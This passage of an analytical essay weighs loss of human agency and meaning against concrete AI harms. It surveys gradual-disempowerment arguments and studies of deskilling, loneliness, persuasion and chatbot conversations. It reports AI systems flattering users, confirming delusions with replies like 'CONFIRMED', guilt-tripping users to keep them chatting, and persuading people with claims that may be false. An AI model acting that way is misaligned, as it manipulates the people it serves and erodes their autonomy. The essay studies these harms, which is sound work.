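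These arguments show that agency matters a good deal, but not that it outweighs everything else. Krook claims that no reward can adequately compensate for losing autonomy, and one of his own examples shows how demanding that claim is. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. If banning human drivers saved only half of those lives, a person who refused every trade would have to accept 600,000 deaths a year so that people could keep driving, and few would agree to that. Bus passengers don't control the steering either, and nobody considers that a catastrophe. It is more plausible that the weight of agency depends on the decision, and that it is small for steering a car and large for choosing a partner or a government.

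By November 2026, leading AI executives were publicly defending human control, at least in politics. Axios had reported that some people at Anthropic thought humans should safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both defended human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called it absurd to attribute the idea to him. Even if AI governed more efficiently, he wrote, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He also called some of the industry's talk about human agency "vibes-based" positioning, since the same companies keep releasing products that automate more work, according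 to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*.

Amodei distinguishes AI that does tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, from AI that governs. The distinction is clear for a cancer drug but much less clear in Kingsland. Drafting an ordinance is a task, but there it produced a law that nobody on the council had written. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governing could pass to AI through thousands of such tasks without anybody deciding that it should.

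Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* instead distinguishes individuals who choose to hand over particular decisions from a few technologists who make that choice for everyone, permanently. By this standard, Amodei's company is already making a political decision by trying to build a general substitute for human labour, because no electorate has approved the attempt. But the essay accepts that machines should take over where they are better at getting people what they want, so its position is more moderate than Krook's and easier to reconcile with self-driving cars.

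### Permanent losses that raise no alarm

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have been able to overthrow terrible governments partly because even a dictatorship needs people to run it and collapses if it fails to meet their basic needs. A government with advanced AI might identify the organisers of a protest before it began and send machines that cannot change sides. Competition could also make people's loss of power hard to reverse, because a country that returned decisions to slower human officials might fall behind countries that didn't.

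Kulveit and colleagues quote one AI researcher's estimate of the danger. Andrew Critch believes there is about a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, most likely after automating enough industries to sustain an economy without humans. He places most of that risk in the 2030s. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk of disempowerment substantial but don't give a number of their own.

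Sienicki and Sienicki would call a loss of influence permanent only if people had no realistic way to regain it. This standard is useful because it separates a long loss of control from lock-in. Britney Spears spent 13 years under her father's control, but a court could still end the arrangement. A society that handed most of its administration to AI but could still take it back would have lost something serious, though not necessarily for good.

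People who put agency first also argue that its loss may go unnoticed. Ball warns that people could reach an outcome they dislike even after making "wise decisions at every step". Spell saved himself some work each time he accepted another document from ChatGPT. Kulveit and colleagues describe milder outcomes in which the economy grows and crime falls, so the change might even look like a success. If gradual losses do not attract the attention that Bowen Wan's death did, somebody has to look for them deliberately.

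But almost any fear could be defended like this, because silence can never count against a theory that predicts it. Kulveit and colleagues partly address the problem by proposing measures such as AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. Researchers could predict what these measures will show by, say, 2030. They would then have to admit that they were wrong if people still made nearly all the important decisions.

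The lack of a remedy is a bigger obstacle to prioritising gradual disempowerment for funding. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. They suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and developing faster democratic procedures. But they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and states would gain so much by evading them. For now, the argument is a stronger reason to fund research into remedies than to move large sums away from programmes that already save lives.

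### Purpose when nobody needs your work

Loss of meaning is a separate problem from loss of power. The philosophers John Danaher and Nick Bostrom have written at length about what people would live for if machines did all the necessary work.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher welcomes the end of paid work. He argues that most jobs are bad for people because they put workers under an employer's power and take up too much of their lives. He worries more about machines also taking over science and other efforts to improve the world. If AI finds the cure for a disease, patients benefit, but no human has achieved anything. Danaher considers whether people should merge with machines to keep up, but prefers a life built around games. He uses the word broadly, following the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In chess,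 for example, computers have been beating world champions since the 1990s, yet people still devote their lives to the game, develop skill at it, and find rivals and friends through it.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme case, in which leisure also loses its point. If machines take only people's jobs, people still have reason to exercise and bring up their children. But a pill might one day replace the exercise, and a robot might be better at comforting the child. Bostrom thinks life would still be worth living, because people could enjoy pleasure and rich experiences, do some things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals. Their ties to one another would also give them reasons to do things in person. If a grandmother wants her grandson to sing at her birthday, a robot with a better voice can't do it for him.

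Both books suggest that people can lose their work without losing their sense of purpose, which weakens the case for treating loss of meaning as an emergency. They also show that people can have meaning without agency. Danaher's players could lead full lives while machines made every important decision, though Ball would probably call that play-acting. Someone who cared only about meaning might accept such a world, but someone who cared about agency would object however much everyone enjoyed the games.

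Some people think that meaning should wait until everyone has food and safety. The best-known version of this view comes from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943) ranked human needs and argued that people attend to hunger and danger before they seek esteem or fulfilment. On this view, a foundation should deal with chatbots that give poor patients deadly advice before it worries about boredom among millionaires.

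But people often ignore Maslow's order. Monks choose poverty, prisoners go on hunger strike and volunteers drown trying to rescue strangers at sea. Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011) analysed surveys from 123 countries and found that people did tend to secure food and safety first, but that respect, friendship and autonomy were linked to greater well-being even among those whose basic needs were unmet. In a study of 132 countries, Shigehiro Oishi and Diener (2014) found that people in poorer countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning, partly because they were more religious.

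That doesn't mean a funder should put meaning first. The monk and the hunger striker accept hardship for themselves, which doesn't entitle anyone to leave a stranger without medical help so that other people can feel useful. They are also exercising agency, so their examples support protecting people's freedom to decide what to suffer for at least as much as protecting meaning.

The political theorist Danielle Allen has a different objection to putting material needs first. In a talk summarised by Harvard's Ash Center, she criticised a model in which the state gives a basic income to people who lose their jobs while companies keep control of the technology. She fears this could produce a divided society in which many people depend on welfare. Better hobbies would not address her objection, which is about who controls the technology.

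### Doubts about the case

Most people have very little power now, but the little they have is worth spending money to protect. A cleaner in Dhaka has no say in AI policy, and one vote almost never decides an election. Kulveit and colleagues point out that she and her coworkers still have some leverage because their employers need them to turn up. A person with no other power has the most to lose if that leverage disappears. Ball also recognizes that individuals have little control, and the Alexander Hamilton Institute quotes an earlier essay in which he wrote that there is no "we" who decides where technology goes. In the lecture he answers that humans collectively are still the main force in world affairs, since no other species seriously competes with them. His answer is weaker because it would still hold if a hundred billionaires ruled everyone else.

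Handing tasks to AI can also give people more control over their lives. A blind man whose phone reads him his post no longer has to show a neighbour his bank statements. Amodei has suggested that AI could help citizens resolve conflicts and find common ground, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. Whether people can still understand a decision, refuse it and take it back is therefore a better measure of what they have lost than how much they delegate. Spell could have rejected any of ChatGPT's drafts, though that freedom is less useful if nobody at city hall remembers how to write an ordinance.

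Earlier losses of work offer some reassurance about purpose. Roughly two in five American workers were in farming around 1900, compared with fewer than two in a hundred today, and the farmers' descendants found other things to do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete for nearly all mental work, including any new jobs. The Austrian village of Marienthal is a less encouraging precedent. After the factory that employed most of the village closed around 1930, the sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers had much more free time but did less with it. Loans from the village library fell by about half. But the villagers were also poor and had not chosen to stop working, so their experience is weak evidence of what people with secure incomes would do.

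Some critics suspect that these worries belong to comfortable people in rich countries. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the modern Western idea of freedom as a central source of meaning would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many cultures. The suspicion seems fair when the worry is that a pill might make exercise pointless, but much less fair when the worry is about political power. Douglass sought freedom by escaping from slavery, and Alsan and colleagues found that poorer people were less willing than richer ones to give up civil liberties during the pandemic.

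### What is human control for?

Ball, who describes himself as an "unapologetic human chauvinist", bases his own defence of human control mainly on history. He argues that people built civilisation and discovered morality and law, so civilisation belongs to them and they should remain in charge of it.

A reviewer in the Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, agrees that people should stay in control but complains that Ball never says what the control is for. Ball talks about wealth, knowledge and freedom, and the reviewer replies that people can have all three without caring about humanity. Ball's position also seems to treat every human activity as equally valuable, however unhealthy. The reviewer would prefer to use AI to make people more virtuous, so that their choices are good as well as free.

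This is a good criticism of the argument from history. Building a company from nothing doesn't give the founder's great-grandchildren the right to run it forever. But the criticism weakens Ball's other argument less. He says he doesn't lose his standing as a citizen when his neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a cleverer machine should change that. Democracies let adults vote without asking what they will do with their votes, partly because citizens disagree about how to live. A government that offered one official account of virtue would have to impose it on everyone who rejected it.

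An appeal to virtue could also backfire. If humans deserve control because they can be virtuous, then a more virtuous machine might deserve it more. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby finds a similar weakness in what he calls "remainder humanism", the habit of defending human worth by pointing to whatever people still do better than machines. In a passage quoted by Wisdom of Crowds, he explains that ChatGPT's fluent prose left scholars who had relied on language with no way forward. Ball avoids this problem because the standing he defends doesn't depend on ability.

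The magazine's practical complaint is harder for him to answer. In its account, Ball proposed restricting information about AI to a trusted few, relying on incentives and agreements with companies instead of direct regulation, and perhaps nationalising the industry. The reviewer expects this to give a monopoly to a few companies, presumably including Ball's employer. The account is hostile and may exaggerate, but if it is broadly right, Ball would protect people from rule by machines by concentrating power in a way that makes a coup easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend nearly the opposite. They want several independent bodies to share access to the most powerful systems so that no group can use them alone. But more organisations with powerful AI could mean more competition, which is the main force behind gradual disempowerment.

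## What evidence is there that people are losing agency or meaning?

Much of the case for putting agency and meaning first is about the future, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. If AI weakens their control over their lives, some sign should be visible by now. Researchers have looked in chat logs, medical clinics and experiments on loneliness and persuasion. Most of the effects they found are small, and some may not be losses of agency.

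### What a measurement would have to show

A sailor who uses satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) would call this a lost skill but not disempowerment, because the sailor can still go where he wants.

To show that AI is taking agency away, a study would have to find that AI has caused a lasting fall in people's ability or power to choose, and that those people reject the loss on reflection. A mother who lets a chatbot plan the family's meals, and is glad to have her evenings back, has only delegated a chore. She would have lost some agency if she later wanted to plan the meals herself and couldn't.

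Causation is hard to establish because lonely or indecisive people may use chatbots more than others do. It is even harder to establish whether people would approve of their chatbot use on reflection. Krook borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, or desires about what to want. A student who gets a chatbot to write every essay, and wishes he didn't want to, resembles a smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke. But another student might approve of the habit only because two years with the chatbot have changed what he cares about. Researchers can ask him what he thinks now, but they can't find out what he would have thought without the chatbot. In practice, they look for regret, or they take the AI away and see what people can still do.

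### Regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They call someone disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

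About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. The researchers mostly measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. They also found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and had acted against their own values in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others described elaborate plots against them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED".

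These rates vary widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of the total. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and its users resembled Claude's, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

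The ratings have some weaknesses. The "severe" level for reality covers both confirming a delusion and supplying made-up information, though an invented statistic is usually just a mistake. The check against human judgement was also lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of a person's, but a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one step of every label except "severe". However, the researchers think they probably undercounted the harm, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they may have had reasons to understate the problem as well as to overstate it.

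Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They may enjoy hearing that they are right, and if so, a company that trains its models on user approval could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that many people may really want to defer to the AI. These conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

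The study's main limit is that it examines one conversation at a time. When it finds a man who regrets a text message, it can't show whether he is worse at making decisions than he was a year ago.

### What people can do when the AI is off

Medicine provides a better test of lasting loss, because clinics record how well doctors perform with and without AI. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using software on some days to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

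The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Before the software was introduced, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found them in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than in the first period. But the researchers did not assign clinics to the software at random, so something else that changed over those months could explain part of the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, though these are rare enough that the study could have missed a change. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills and found only this study.

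A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before they used the software, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. Neither group's rate after stopping differed significantly from its rate before starting.

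Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may decline during use and then recover. The experienced Norwegians also had little reason to rely on the software, because they had gained nothing from it. The trial was too small to settle the matter, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp.

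A doctor who finds fewer growths without AI software can still choose how to live and work. But her hospital may have less choice if it can no longer stop using the software without missing cancers.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment on skills with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with a plain version of GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than students without it, but then scored 17% lower than those students on an exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the loss. This is good evidence that AI can make people learn less, and that its design matters. The exam came soon after the practice, though, so it is weak evidence about whether the students would catch up.

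### Loneliness and dependence

Friends and relatives are a large part of what makes most lives feel worthwhile, so loneliness can make life feel less meaningful. Loneliness is not itself a loss of agency, but someone who depends on a chatbot for company may find it hard to stop using it.

Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, report an experiment that randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group was less lonely afterward than the one-day group (a regression coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03). The difference was still there two weeks after they had started using AI again (−0.16, p = 0.02).

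Most participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity, so the result concerns ordinary use rather than romantic relationships with chatbots. A likely explanation is that people ask ChatGPT for help, with a spreadsheet for example, instead of asking a colleague. Random assignment makes this the best evidence that ordinary use of AI causes some loneliness. However, participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, and the two-week group may have expected to feel better. It is also puzzling that the benefit lasted. If using AI replaces contact with other people, loneliness should have returned when participants started using it again, unless the break gave them new habits.

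In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned the conversation topics and whether people typed or spoke. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03, on a four-point scale), saw less of other people (−0.05, on a scale from 0 to 5) and became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (0.10, on a five-point scale).

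The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, did not control how long people talked. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup. Average loneliness fell slightly during the study, but without a group that used no chatbot, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT or the season caused the drop. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so we can learn little from the study about people who chat for hours.

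Researchers have tested companion apps, which people use as friends or partners and which seem more likely to create dependence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for three weeks, and the chatting had no significant overall effect on their social lives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial of the same design with 183 participants. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

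The same article describes an audit of six major companion apps. Five of them used tactics such as guilt to keep users talking when they said goodbye, and these tactics significantly increased engagement in a test on the general population. The tactics threaten autonomy more clearly than loneliness does because they play on people's feelings instead of giving them a reason to stay, but a few extra minutes of chat are not a lasting loss.

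Three weeks may be too short for dependence to develop. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but those who dropped out may have differed in ways the correction could not capture. The study also did not assign companions at random, so people whose lives were getting worse may have kept using their chatbots for comfort. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots altogether, which suggests that many people can quit.

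According to the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, dependence and the displacement of human contact have been documented in some groups of users, but researchers have not yet measured them as effects of AI on whole populations.

### Persuasion

A person can also lose autonomy by adopting opinions that somebody else has planted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

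The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

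The AI won mainly by supplying more material. Its replies averaged 294 words and began arriving in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

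Changing one's mind after hearing good arguments is an exercise of autonomy, so the size of the shift is not in itself alarming. It is more worrying that people could hardly tell good arguments from bad. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost uncorrelated with how many of the claims were false (r = 0.05). Human persuaders can exploit the same weakness, but they can't produce claims as quickly as AI.

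The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 people five to ten months later and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, though a shift of two points could still decide a close election, and the experiment did not test the effect of hundreds of conversations. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, whereas real voters can end the conversation whenever they like.

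Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone has access to the same AI, the companies that build the models could threaten people's political power by deciding which positions the models will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

### Decisions in governments and companies

Losses of agency inside institutions are harder to study, because outsiders rarely see how an organisation reaches its decisions. The public knows how Kingsland wrote its ordinances only because the city manager gave a journalist his chat history. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of the thinking is still the members' own.

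In December 2024, US federal agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI and marked 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. Such an inventory counts a tool that summarises emails and one that screens benefit claims as one use each, and it doesn't show how often officials overrule either. The European Union has a more useful measure, but only for content moderation. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report their decisions to remove or restrict posts and state whether they made them by automated means. A government could keep a similar record of its own decisions on permits, benefits or fines.

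Even a perfect record of this kind would miss much of what happened in Kingsland, because the council voted on every ordinance and the record would show humans making every decision. To find out how much influence the council members had given up, someone would also have to count how often they changed a draft, or ask them afterwards what they had voted for.

### Work and purpose

Most of the evidence on losing one's work comes from unemployment unrelated to AI. The psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed people over time. On average, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people with jobs. The studies over time suggest that unemployment is both a cause and a result of distress. But unemployment usually brings poverty and shame along with idleness, while people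 who lost their work to AI might face only idleness if a government paid them well.

Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They gave some people paid work, gave others the same amount of cash without work, and compared both with a control group. Work improved people's mental well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay. This suggests that a basic income would not replace everything a job provides. But refugees in a camp have very little else to do, so the benefit might be smaller for people with hobbies, clubs and family to occupy them.

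A German study suggests that shame is part of the reason unemployment makes people unhappy. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although their daily lives and incomes had hardly changed. They still had no work, but nobody expected them to have any. If AI ended most jobs, people might stop expecting one another to work, and much of the misery of unemployment might disappear. If it ended only some jobs, those who lost theirs could feel as ashamed as unemployed people do today.

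Evidence about AI itself is much thinner. In four experiments with 3,562 people, Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) found that after people did a task with generative AI, such as drafting an email, their motivation fell by about 11% and their boredom rose by about 20% when they moved on to another task alone. These are feelings at the end of a short session, so they don't show that people lose their sense of purpose in life.

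Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella (2025) studied German workers from 2000 to 2020 and found little sign that those in occupations more exposed to AI had become less satisfied or less mentally healthy. A second measure, based on workers' own reports of using AI, did show small falls in satisfaction. The data end before ChatGPT existed. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) offers no usable evidence. It claimed that 82% of scientists at a large company enjoyed their work less after AI took over much of the work of coming up with ideas, but in 2025 MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data.

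None of these studies measured whether people who had lost their main tasks to generative AI still found their lives worthwhile a few years later. There may not yet be many such people, since economists had seen no major displacement of workers by October 2026. So far, there is very limited evidence either way on whether AI is taking away people's sense of purpose.

### Measuring agency across a society

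The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes human autonomy among the risks it assesses. It cites early evidence linking reliance on AI to weaker critical thinking and to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it. It also reports that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. The report dates from February 2026. Later results from Pedersen and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues, and Kraut and Yang make lasting loss of skill look somewhat less certain, and strengthen the case that AI affects people's opinions and social lives.

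All of this concerns individuals, whereas gradual disempowerment would happen to a whole society. Sienicki and Sienicki propose two quantities for that scale. The first, H_agency, describes how much influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong and effective influence. The second, Q_agency, is the probability that people will avoid losing that influence permanently:

Q_agency = P(no permanent loss of agency, given F)

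Here F stands for a particular AI-driven process, such as a state handing its tax and benefit systems to AI. People who lose influence and later regain it count as having avoided permanent loss.

H can be low when Q is high, and the reverse. Suppose a military government with old generals and hostile neighbours uses AI to suppress its opponents. Its people might have an H of 0.1 and a Q of 0.9, because they have almost no influence now but will very probably recover it. In a comfortable democracy that is losing the last officials who know how to run anything without AI, H might be 0.7 and Q only 0.4. Trials and surveys measure something closer to H, while people who fear gradual disempowerment are mostly worried about Q.

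These example values are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki supply no real ones. They say that H is not a calibrated scale and does not specify how influence is distributed, so a country where a few families decide everything could score the same as one where everybody has a modest say. Q is even harder to measure, because nobody can observe a probability of permanent loss. Researchers would have to estimate it from a model of how societies recover, and even a country that had not recovered by a given date might recover later.

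Parts of H could be measured by taking the AI away, as Pedersen and colleagues did when they tested doctors. A city might draft a randomly chosen tenth of its ordinances without AI and compare them with the rest on drafting time, errors and how well council members understood what they had passed. If drafting without AI took longer and produced worse results each year, the city would know it was losing the ability to do without AI before that ability was gone.

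### Slow losses and short studies

Suppose AI reduced people's ability to run their own affairs by 1% a year. A four-week trial would have to detect a fall of less than a tenth of 1%, which is far too small to show up among a thousand participants. But after 30 years, people would have lost about a quarter of that ability.

The same calculation can make almost any small harm look enormous, because it assumes that the losses add up. Some effects fade instead. Persuasion wore off within months, and the Norwegian doctors' results are consistent with skills recovering. People may also learn to use chatbots more carefully, as many have learned to ignore spam. So small effects in short studies neither establish nor rule out a slow loss across a society.

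Longer trials would help, but they would still compare people who live in the same society. A participant who gives up ChatGPT for a year still works with colleagues who use it, applies to employers who screen candidates with it and lives under rules that officials drafted with it. If AI reduced everyone's influence by the same amount, the trial would show no difference between participants who gave it up and those who kept using it.

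## Are some AI harms upstream of others?

Direct evidence that people are losing agency is still thin, but another argument for protecting agency first is that losing it could lead to many other harms, which protecting it would help prevent. An upstream harm is one that causes other harms, makes them more likely, or removes the means of correcting them. Each of these three claims needs its own kind of evidence.

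### Three meanings of "upstream"

The mistaken $25 fee in Kingsland's water ordinance may be a small example of one harm causing another. On this reading, the council gave up much of its influence over its own laws, and any owner who paid the fee twice lost money as a result. Supporting that claim would require showing that the error came from the chatbot's draft and that a council writing its own ordinances would have avoided it. Towns made mistakes before ChatGPT existed, so the best evidence would come from comparing errors in similar towns that do and don't use it.

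A race between AI developers is a better example of a harm that makes others more likely. Suppose a company cuts its safety testing from eight weeks to two because a rival is about to launch. The model may turn out to be harmless, and if it does hurt someone, it may be impossible to prove that six more weeks would have revealed the fault. The race still raises the chance of harm, just as speeding raises the chance of a crash. To find evidence of this, researchers would have to look across many releases and check whether companies test for less time when rivals are close behind, and whether models that get less testing cause more incidents. Even then, companies may rush most when they have built something unusually capable, so the model's capabilities might explain the incidents better than the rush does.

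Robert Williams could sue, and his lawsuit made Detroit limit how its police use facial recognition. If a government used AI to control the courts and newspapers, the same software would make no more mistakes, but nobody could make the police stop relying on it. Suppose the software leads to ten wrongful arrests a month. If a court intervenes after three months, 30 people are wrongly arrested, and if nobody intervenes for three years, 360 are. Losing the court makes the harm twelve times as large, even though the software makes mistakes at the same rate. The relevant evidence is therefore how long harms last, such as whether places with independent courts withdraw faulty systems sooner.

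People who establish one of these claims sometimes write as if they had established another. For example, evidence that a race makes accidents more likely does not prove that ending the race would stop them.

### Races, companies and broken information

Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes Peter Slattery of the Delphi team, who calls competitive dynamics, one of the survey's 24 risks, "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". This risk covers races between companies or countries, which have reasons to move quickly, resist constraints and spend too little on safety when they expect AI to bring a major economic or strategic advantage. Slattery was not describing power centralization or the loss of human agency, as people who put agency first might hope. Grey and Segerie similarly class races as a "risk amplifier", along with accidents, corporate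 indifference and failures to cooperate. Both accounts mostly support the claim that races make other harms more likely and more severe, which is weaker than the direct causation that Slattery's word "creates" suggests.

AI races are probably the most convincing candidate for an upstream harm, but they can cause both concrete harms and threats to human agency, so they don't settle which should come first. A race can push a company to release a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. It can also push firms and states to hand decisions to AI, which is the main mechanism of gradual disempowerment. Someone might want to slow the race to prevent deaths, the loss of human influence, or both. Races do most of their damage through other harms, so the experts who gave them one of the highest severity scores were probably counting harms that appear elsewhere on their list.

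Competition can reduce harm too. A company that loses customers to a safer rival has more reason to improve its product than a monopolist does. The effect of competition depends on whether customers can recognise a safer product and whether the people at risk are customers. Patients may abandon a chatbot that gives bad advice, but victims of an AI-aided attack cannot protect themselves by switching products.

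The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* that a critique of AI should instead begin with the consolidation of power in the largest technology companies. They think the pursuit of profit can blind people to discrimination, child sexual abuse and the exploitation of workers, which makes these harms worse for disadvantaged communities. Their accompanying journal article, *AI and the falling sky* (2024), is mainly about the attention given to extinction. It does not trace these harms to corporate power, but it does describe a conflict of interest when companies that profit from AI also lead the debate about its ethics. If a company can influence which harms people discuss, the harms it causes may go uncorrected for longer.

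But some of these harms don't depend on large companies. Anyone with a freely available model can make fake sexual images, so breaking up the biggest developers would not stop that abuse. A breakup could also intensify the race between developers. A company without rivals would have less reason to rush, but it would have enormous power over everyone else. A funder who reduces either the concentration of power or the race may therefore make the other worse.

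Researchers also disagree about the direction of causation. Grey and Segerie treat power concentration mainly as a result of AI's spread through society, while Jecker and colleagues treat it as the starting point. Both could be right if powerful companies use their influence to obtain rules that make them more powerful.

Research on existential risk offers little help. Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found little work on politics or the power of large technology companies, according to Human-IST (2026), a research institute at the University of Fribourg. The claim about corporate power is therefore largely untested in this literature, though scholars in other fields have long studied such power.

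A broken information system could be upstream in all three senses. Jecker and colleagues argue that misinformation undermines autonomy when people choose a college based on falsehoods, and undermines democracy when voters see campaign advertisements full of deepfakes. Misinformation can also make much larger disasters more likely. Conspiracy theories help infectious diseases spread, and false claims about climate solutions reduce support for those solutions. People who can't agree on facts may also struggle to correct mistakes, for example when an official dismisses a genuine recording of police violence as a deepfake.

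Yet people refused vaccines and believed conspiracy theories long before chatbots existed, so this is an upstream AI harm only if AI makes the problem worse. The persuasion experiments offer limited evidence that it does, since most of AI's effect wore off within months. Stronger evidence would come from comparing outcomes such as vaccination rates in similar communities exposed to very different amounts of AI-made misinformation.

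### Political agency and the means of correction

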